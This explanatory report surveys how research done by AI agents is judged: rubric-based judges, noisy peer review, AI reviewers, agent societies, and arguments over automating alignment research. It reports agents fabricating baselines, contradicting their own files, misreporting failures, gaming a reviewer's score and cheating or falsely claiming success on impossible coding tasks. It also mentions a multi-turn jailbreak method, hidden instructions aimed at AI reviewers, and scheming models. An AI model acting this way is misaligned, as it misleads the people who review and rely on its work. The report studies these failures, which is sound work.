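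GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions and also came first. Language models sometimes favour text that resembles their own. Grading each paper four times wouldn't remove such a bias, because it would affect all four grades.

To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubrics. It ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with open weights) in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had, so OpenAI's lead is unlikely to be due only to a judge favouring its own company's models. But the second judge passed twice as many submissions on integrity, so the exact pass rates depend on the judge. Even if the official total of 21 passes doubled, more than two thirds of the 135 submissions would still fail. The two judges also ran on different scaffolds, so the difference between their grades may not come from the models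 alone.

Neither judge was perfectly consistent. Welleck and colleagues had each judge grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 87% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude was slightly more consistent on individual conditions. Under strict grading, one changed answer can alter a paper's overall grade, so small inconsistencies matter more.

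The scientists also read three of the agents' papers for each direction, without knowing which agent had written them. They made 41 comments on whether the papers had achieved the goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. The rubrics covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists named, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. Agreement was lower on whether the papers matched the quality and impact of the scientists' own work. The rubrics covered 75% of the 73 criticisms on this question, and the judge agreed on 64% of those covered.

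This is good evidence that the rubrics detect the faults scientists care about, but weaker evidence that they would identify a success. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could reveal faults the judge had missed, but not cases where the judge had failed a paper over something no scientist would mind. The scientists also had no paper that passed every gate, so they could not check whether such a paper would match their own view of success.

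### Conditions as a new target

The agents in this test were not trained on these rubrics. Companies could train future agents to meet such conditions, and Welleck and colleagues hope their benchmark will help people develop better research agents. As with any other proxy metric, agents trained this way could learn to meet the conditions without doing better research.

One scientist's comment suggests that the proxy might fail first in judging whether an agent has grounded its method in earlier research. The rubric for a materials science paper included conditions on this, and the judge rated them well satisfied because the paper compared its method with several others in detail. The scientist did not dispute the comparisons but objected that they summarised earlier work without explaining why it led to this method. An agent trained against the judge would learn to write more comparisons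 but might not learn to build on earlier work, because the judge could not tell the two apart.

Welleck and colleagues suggest adding new conditions as scientists find new weaknesses. This should help with faults that someone can describe precisely. Other criticisms, such as a complaint that the papers did not tell a story or guide the reader through the findings, would be hard to turn into a condition. Welleck and colleagues leave such judgements to expert reviewers.

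### Results that no condition anticipates

A scientist who writes the conditions before the research has to guess what a good answer will look like. For the work on differential equations, Claude wrote a first draft of the conditions that banned most changes to the design of the neural network. The scientist removed the ban, so that an agent could change the design if it explained and tested the change. Otherwise, the judge would have had to fail a better network for breaking a rule. A scientist who read the draft less carefully might have left the ban in.

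Conditions can also assume the answer to the research question. One exploratory direction is to test whether an extended model of a quantum chip reproduces the behaviour of waves in a plasma. One condition for success is that the model agrees with a standard equation at four or more settings, within a tolerance the agent has chosen beforehand. Read literally, this condition would fail a paper that convincingly showed that the model does not reproduce the waves, even though that result would answer the question.

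A valuable result may have nothing to do with the original direction. In the shadow evaluation on personas, the grader singled out an unexpected finding about emergent misalignment. Nobody would have written a condition for it, so it would have earned no credit under a rubric about controlling traits. These rubrics are best suited to testing whether an agent can carry out a direction that a scientist already understands fairly well. They could replace a metric to decide when the work is finished and whether others can rely on it, but they don't help choose the direction, and they may discourage an agent from leaving it for a better one.

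### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has used rubrics to evaluate AI on tasks from real jobs, with people doing the grading. The project grew out of Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed regularly testing AI on such tasks. The researcher Anson Ho tried this first, and the agents failed every task. Epoch then expanded the experiment into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports.

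According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would have, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades AI systems on the rubric items Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. The score is the share of items met, and 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%.

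Hong and colleagues warn against reading this average as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met mostly the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work behind it. The same caution applies to the 84% of direction-specific conditions that GPT-6 Astra met in *Into the Unknown*.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Zhong and colleagues also concluded that models are weak at getting from a direction to a concrete approach.

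In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A score would not have revealed this mistake. The 22% figure was correct and would have passed a check against the logs, but the agent had misunderstood what it measured.

Epoch's standard partly reflects its house style. For one graphic, Claude Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts to learn from but produced something far more cluttered than the designer's version, which another organisation might have minded less. But Epoch can check its rubric in practice by using the models for any task they pass. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate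 that step.

None of the six models that Hong tested in a later round met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

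## Using reviewers in place of a metric

Conditions written in advance can catch a missing experiment or an unsupported claim, but someone still has to judge whether the finished paper is good. Research communities leave that judgment to peer reviewers. For an autonomous research system, a review can be a verdict that helps outsiders decide whether to take a result seriously, or feedback during the project that helps the agent decide what to change and when to stop. Feedback requires a better reviewer, because an agent can adapt its work to whatever the reviewer likes.

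### AI-written papers that passed peer review

The AI Scientist writes machine-learning papers, from the first idea to the final manuscript. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the usual acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to whatever the outcome.

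People didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true of these three papers, but it doesn't show how often the system writes one that good. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so about two of three average submissions would have been accepted. The team's own researchers judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%.

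Zochi, a research agent from the company Intology, passed a harder test later in 2025. Intology announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a Zochi paper for its main programme. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. Intology submitted only this paper, which it considered worth publishing. People supplied the general topic, "novel jailbreaking methods", and Zochi chose the approach, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, fixed small errors, checked the results and code, and replied to the reviewers.

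The paper's subject also had a natural metric, the attack success rate. Zochi's method, Tempest, tries to get past a model's safety training over several turns of conversation, and it succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4. The paper's acceptance is therefore better evidence about benchmarkable problems than about open-ended ones.

### How much an acceptance proves

Peer review is noisy. NeurIPS organisers measured the noise in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021.

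These figures look better than they are, because two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by chance. If both accept a share p of papers at random, they disagree on a share

2p(1 − p)

In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so by pure chance they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. *The Review Lottery* (2026) models the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025, and its simulated committees disagree about as often as the real NeurIPS ones did in 2021, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to NeurIPS.

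An acceptance still carries some information. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance with the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee had rejected. But 15% is high enough to cause trouble when a developer can submit many papers. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each of which a committee would reject, and a developer sends them all to a second committee. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

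1 − 0.851¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

A developer who then mentions only the acceptance, as Kirgis and colleagues warned, makes the agent look better than it is.

Reviewers are especially inconsistent about which papers are the best. The two committees in 2021 picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also depend on what will interest a broad audience. Still, a conference that accepted only its favourites would make more arbitrary decisions. One committee's choices would also give an agent little help in identifying the most important of several sound papers.

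### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Reviewers can also judge proposals, which would let an agent rank its ideas without testing them. Two linked studies tested how well this works. In the first, 49 researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models, and 79 reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

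Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 from researchers and 24 from the agent, to 43 experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
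|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people carried the ideas out, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and this difference was statistically significant on every measure.

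The comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple baseline, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which proposal reviewers had rarely raised. In six projects, the researchers had replaced an expensive human evaluation in the AI's proposal with an automatic one, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusion. The agent's tournament may also have contributed, because it selected ideas by how good they looked as proposals.

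These ideas all concerned prompting, and the model dates from 2024, so newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. Reviewers would still have difficulty predicting from a proposal how the finished project will score. On most measures the two scores were only weakly correlated, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. An agent that discards ideas based on such reviews will lose many good ones, so a small experiment is often worth the money.

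### Critics inside the research loop

In the shadow evaluations, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the right objections, and the agents answered them with caveats. ScientistTwo, a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), gives its critics more power. It pairs most stages of a project with a critic agent that can accept the work, reject it or send it back for improvement, up to a fixed number of rounds.

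Each project starts from a published paper with its code and benchmarks. One critic checks whether the agents have found enough limitations in the published method to suggest an improvement, and another checks whether the resulting ideas are new. Other critics compare each idea's results with the published method's, first on part of the data and then on all of it. Another critic examines the ablation study, in which the system removes parts of the new method to see what each contributes. Some of these decisions rest on benchmark results and others on a model's judgement.

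An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft paper from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one agent plans experiments to answer the reviewer's objections, a second runs them and a third revises the paper. A final reviewer can still require a better method. In one project on making a model forget selected data, this final reviewer judged the agents' method inadequate even though it had already outscored the published method, 0.897 to 0.705. The agents then found a version that scored 0.916.

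When a critic in ScientistTwo decides that more work is necessary, the system keeps the resulting change only if the new results are better, and it judges success largely by the benchmark. An agent trying to explain emergent misalignment could use the same critics, but it would have no comparable test of whether a revised explanation was better.

The system beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. Nam and colleagues also measured what the review rounds added to 49 of the papers, using the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that took no part in the revisions.

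| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: papers accepted | Independent reviewer: average score | Independent reviewer: papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 23 of 49 | 5.6 | 24 of 49 |
| One | 6.9 | 39 of 49 | 5.8 | 36 of 49 |
| Two | 7.6 | 46 of 49 | 5.7 | 34 of 49 |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the benefits carry over to a reviewer the system never saw. The first round supports this, since the independent reviewer accepted twelve more papers, although its average score barely changed. In the second round, ScholarPeer's score kept rising while the independent reviewer's verdicts got slightly worse. By then the agents seem to have been learning how to raise ScholarPeer's score more than improving the research. This pattern is expected when an agent optimises a proxy, and it appeared after two rounds, without any training.

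### Reviewers who can see the code

The Stanford reviewer is a limited check because it reads only the manuscript. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. It gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' average scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewer, since the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted. But the AI reviewer's gap is still small, so the average of 5.7 for ScientistTwo's papers is weak evidence that they match accepted human work.

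Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, ResearchArena, tested what changes when a reviewer can also inspect the work behind a paper. Three commercial coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science, 117 in all. The Stanford reviewer scored the manuscripts. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, which they could read but not alter. Two of the researchers also checked each paper by hand.

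| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Change when reviewers saw code and logs | Papers that contradicted their own files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code matched the average human submission to ICLR when reviewers saw only the manuscripts. Its lead over Codex almost disappeared when they could also open the files. Codex tended to write modest pilot studies and report their results accurately, but reviewers who saw only the manuscript could not credit this accuracy. Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run.

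Access to the files is probably not the only reason for the lower scores. The second set of reviews came from different models with more detailed instructions, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also had no code-based reviews of human papers for comparison. But scores dropped least for the agent whose papers best matched its files, as one would expect if the files mattered.

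AI reviewers that could see the files were still less demanding than people. Both kinds of AI review counted honesty about a negative result as a strength, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not do. They judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The most common weakness was in the experiments, about half of which were too small for the claims they were meant to support. Codex did not consistently improve in a repeat with much faster hardware.

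### A society of 936 AI scientists

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 coauthors released *A Society of AI Scientists*, which reports the largest test so far of agents reviewing one another. Maier describes the test in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server, set up 229 chat rooms and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

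Besides correcting their own claims, the agents sometimes withdrew a paper. Near the end, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

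The journal's ordinary referees saw only the text. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation. Their criticism therefore gave the editor almost no help in telling a flawed paper from a corrected one.

Testing the referees' criticisms with code made the reviews far more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. If a referee suspects that a result depends on one odd data set, for example, someone can check by removing that data set and repeating the analysis. A reviewer can thus turn part of an open-ended dispute into a question with a definite answer, even though nobody could have listed the right questions before reading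 the paper.

Code helped less with interpretation. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The TabPFN agent made the same mistake in its shadow evaluation. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported the study as finding that agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour needs care because it rests on ratings by two Gemini models that read only the text. They rated 202 agent papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour than 202 human preprints, but all 21 text-only judges the study tested failed a simple check with scrambled text. The agents'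 overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from the human ones.

The Gemini judges rated the human preprints only 0.39 points higher for novelty. In a second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without it losing old skills), 90% of 166 human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test set-ups of their own.

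The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because all the human papers had passed review at major conferences, where novelty counts, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. The first may understate it, because AI reviews may undervalue novelty. In their comparison of human and AI research ideas, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that these reviews concentrate on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty. A shortage of new ideas is plausible on either measure, but its size is uncertain.

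Feedback may have made the shortage worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. A reviewer's score can narrow a search just as a benchmark can.

### More results than people can review

Agents can now produce research faster than people can judge it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a subject, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months.

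They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September 2026, and a proof assistant had verified some of the results. The unchecked part may contain major errors, or its results may be correct but already known. A fresh agent had reviewed every result, but we can't tell from this how many errors such reviews miss.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that journals and conferences assume an author has checked the work before reviewers see it. When one person's agents produce more than that person can read, reviewers receive work that nobody has checked. They cite a survey of 637 British and American scientists that shows a milder version of this problem. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

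A ResearchArena paper cost about $9 to produce, while Si and colleagues paid expert reviewers $50 per review and collected about four reviews per project. At that rate, human review would cost more than twenty times as much as producing the paper. The agents' journal paid less than four cents per review, but those were mostly the text-only reviews that hardly distinguished flawed drafts from corrected ones. Reviews that include running the code cost somewhere in between, and an agent can do much of that work.

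### A reliable reviewer would be a new metric

Many tasks are easier to judge than to do. If that is true of research, an agent could write a hundred papers and let a reviewer pick out the good ones. How well this works depends on how often the reviewer accepts good papers (t) and bad ones (f):

odds that an accepted paper is good = odds before review × t / f

The AI Scientist includes an Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on human-written ICLR papers and compared it with the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. On recent papers, both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers, but the Automated Reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 83% of the papers it should have accepted and 52% of those it should have rejected. A human committee, judged against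 the other committee's decisions, accepted 48% and 17%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 1.6 for the Automated Reviewer and 2.8 for the committee.

If ten of the agent's hundred papers were good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of them, along with 47 bad ones. A human committee would accept about five good papers and 15 bad ones. A reader couldn't trust either list, but the committee's would be better, despite the equal accuracy. The two tests used papers from different conferences, and "good" here means only that another set of reviewers approved, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference in the kind of error.

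Combining several reviews would help if their mistakes were independent, but agents in the society of 936 shared blind spots because so many ran on the same families of models. Using different models can make recommendations inconsistent. Torres (2026), in *No. 032* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a study in which review recommendations for the same papers varied by a factor of six from one model to another.

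Besides using a better reviewer to filter papers, developers could use its scores as rewards in training, so that models learn to do research that scores well. Si and colleagues propose a version of this for research ideas. They would train a "proxy reward model" on past experiments to predict whether an idea will work, then use it to rank new ideas or to reward a model that is learning to generate them.

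At that point the reviewer would be a metric in the full sense, so any question it could score would become benchmarkable and the problems with proxies would return. It would not be enough for the reviewer to agree with human reviewers on ordinary papers, because training would push models towards the unusual papers it misjudged. ScientistTwo's second round of revision is a mild example of this. People have also begun to exploit AI reviewers directly. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes cases where authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in the figures of published papers.

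A reviewer that ran the code would be harder to fool, since a model could not raise its score just by writing more persuasively. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the interpretation was right. The most trustworthy signal in these studies came from carrying out an idea and having several experts read the result. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of skilled work to do this for 43 ideas, which is far too few to train a model on. Agents could run the experiments much more cheaply, but a poor result might then mean either that the idea was bad or that the agent had tested it badly.

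## When the judges of research are unreliable

Tests of AI reviewers usually treat human experts' verdicts as correct. This works if the experts are mostly right, or if their mistakes are random enough to cancel out. Neither condition holds on a hard-to-supervise task, so an answer that satisfies every expert may still be false, and asking more experts doesn't help.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research is full of such tasks, which lie at the difficult, fuzzy end of the scale from crisp to fuzzy. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing another objective. In their scenario, the agents make ordinary errors that nobody notices, and a company releases a dangerous model because the research seems to show that it is safe.

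### Why nobody can measure alignment directly

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then joins the research on its own successor. An error in one assessment can therefore affect all later ones.

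Researchers cannot safely give a model the chance to cause serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal signals, and experiments on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. These produce plenty of numbers, but it is hard to supervise decisions about what the numbers imply about a more capable model in situations that no test covered.

Scientists in other fields also rely on fallible judgement, but later experiments tend to expose their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment research, a mistake might be discovered only through a catastrophe, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

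This is less of a problem for today's models. Companies can deploy them and correct the failures they observe, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment is often easy to catch now. Their argument concerns a later stage, when a model could do irreversible harm and evidence from weaker models may no longer apply.

### Why errors in automated research may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse with agents. The first is optimisation pressure. Companies train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers would catch 80 of an agent's 100 errors, and training removes 75 of those 80. The agent now makes 25 errors, and reviewers miss 20 of them. The research has improved, but a favourable review is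 now a poorer guide to whether it is sound.

Agents may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that people would not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to correct once someone has seen it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from details that a human reviewer would never check.

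Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to share mistakes, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between results. A safety argument for a superintelligent system might use concepts that people cannot follow, in which case they could not find any errors in it, however much time they had.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The agents in the society of 936 had shared blind spots, which supports the concern about correlated mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But people caught those cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody can count the errors that everyone missed, so the claim that they are more common in automated research is still a prediction.

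### Ten studies with a flaw in common

Even a set of sound papers can lead to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much this shared reliance could matter.

Suppose a study of this kind has a positive result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. One positive result then favours safety by 2 to 1. If ten independent studies are all positive, the combined evidence is

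(0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

Someone who started at even odds would now put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten studies positive regardless of the truth. The probabilities of ten positive results become

if the model is safe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.197

if the model is scheming: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

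The evidence now favours safety by only about 2 to 1, so the ten studies together are worth roughly as much as one, and the chance of scheming is about a third. If the model were scheming, ten genuine positive results would be very unlikely, about 1 in 10,000, so a shared flaw would be a far better explanation of them. Even if the chance of a shared flaw were only 1%, the evidence would favour safety by about 12 to 1.

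More positive results from studies based on the same theory would weaken the evidence for safety. Twenty positive results out of twenty would favour safety by just 1.1 to 1, because the longer a perfect record gets, the more likely it is to be due to the flaw. Eight positive results out of ten would be much stronger evidence, at 28 to 1, because the flaw would have made all ten positive. Real flaws seldom make every result positive, but one study that avoids the shared theory can still be stronger evidence than many that depend on it.

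Researchers can account for a known dependence between pieces of evidence, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal signals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map such dependences. But researchers can only map the dependences they notice, and new ones can appear suddenly. If several papers rule out a model manipulating its own training, their conclusions will all fail at once when a model learns to do so.

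An agent could instead pick a few key papers, which would make the calculation simpler. But people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter, which is just as hard to check.

### Training agents for work that people cannot grade

If experts approve wrong answers, training agents to win their approval won't make the agents right. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives and have doubts about both.

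Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers and rely on the skill generalising to the harder task. Suppose they want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns what drives models' behaviour. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict their results. To find out whether the skill had carried over, the developers would have to grade the agent's experiments, which they could not do in the first place.

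Some people expect training on more and more verifiable tasks to produce good judgement in general, and they can cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are reliable judges of writing, so models could learn it directly from feedback. The models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how they will do on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

The other approach is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. In decomposition, people and AI systems divide a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person may have to judge only the point that decides the dispute.

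Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how far an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model applies to a new model. Decomposition helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The answers also have to be combined. Debate suits deductive arguments, where one false step defeats the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. A judge could assess all ten studies in the earlier example correctly and still make the mistake of multiplying the results to get 1,024 to 1.

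### Using experiments to improve the judges

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work they check whether a metric has improved, and in "normal science" they test ideas with experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. The categories do not depend on how much insight the work requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions.

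Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Experiments on AI models are also fast, and researchers have unusually full access to the models. He proposes automating this empirical work first, to the level of the best human experts, and then having agents run large numbers of experiments on the evaluation methods themselves.

A developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Groups of physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, each using a different form of debate or decomposition, and string theorists could judge which group got closest. For conceptual work, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also study generalisation by training a model on easy physics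 problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade. The results would be evidence about how the model generalises to problems too hard for people to grade.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, that there may be no second attempt if it is wrong, and that oversight has limits. A crowd of untrained workers probably could not evaluate string theory, no matter how small each worker's part of the task. Bowkis and colleagues propose some of the same experiments as Carlsmith, including tests on finished research that a model has not seen.

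Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues partly about how much difficult judgement is needed before agents can take over. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that ordinary empirical research, with people doing most of the conceptual work, can produce agents as good at alignment research as the best humans. Bowkis and colleagues think these ordinary experiments already depend on hard judgements about what to test and what the results mean, so undetected errors could build up well before agents become that capable.

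String theorists can confirm that the other physicists reached the right result, but nobody can look up whether a future model is scheming. Carlsmith would extrapolate to such cases from many checkable ones, whereas Bowkis and colleagues want a well-tested theory of generalisation or some way to grade the real task. The experiments seem worth running on either view, because an oversight method that fails on string theory should not be trusted with a safety assessment. Success would be weaker evidence, since the method might depend on something that string theory has and alignment lacks.

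### Agents that build their own tests

In the weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic described, agents raised the score on a metric that people had designed. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well agents can design metrics themselves.

Established benchmarks can be too expensive to run after every small change to a model, so an agent improving a model would benefit from a cheaper substitute. In *EvalResearchBench*, an agent has to build one that covers coding, professional work and reasoning. It can see some models' scores on six established benchmarks and try out questions on four models. It has three hours, $100 for its own model use and $100 for trials. It must submit at least 100 questions, with a weight for each and programs to grade the answers, and cannot change them afterwards.

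Zhang and colleagues then ran each suite of questions on 13 models, nine of which the agent had not been able to use. They compared the results with 14 benchmarks, including eight whose scores the agent had never seen. One measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of models that the suite puts in the same order as the benchmark. An uninformative suite gets 50%. The other, called Score, also depends on whether the marks themselves are similar:

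Score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x is the models' marks on the suite and y is their marks on the benchmark. If the marks are identical, Score is 100. Suppose instead that every model's mark is exactly 20 points higher on the suite than on the benchmark, and that the marks on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Pairwise agreement is still 100%, because the models are in the same order, but Score is only 33.

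| Who built the suite | Score on visible benchmarks | Score on hidden benchmarks | Pairwise agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 63.5% |
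| Random sample of public questions | 9.3 | 16.0 | 68.3% |

A ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, built a suite so expensive that the assessment ran out of money partway through. Cost did not predict quality well: Grok's suite had the highest pairwise agreement and cost $8.63 to run on all the models, while Fable 5.1's cost $109.

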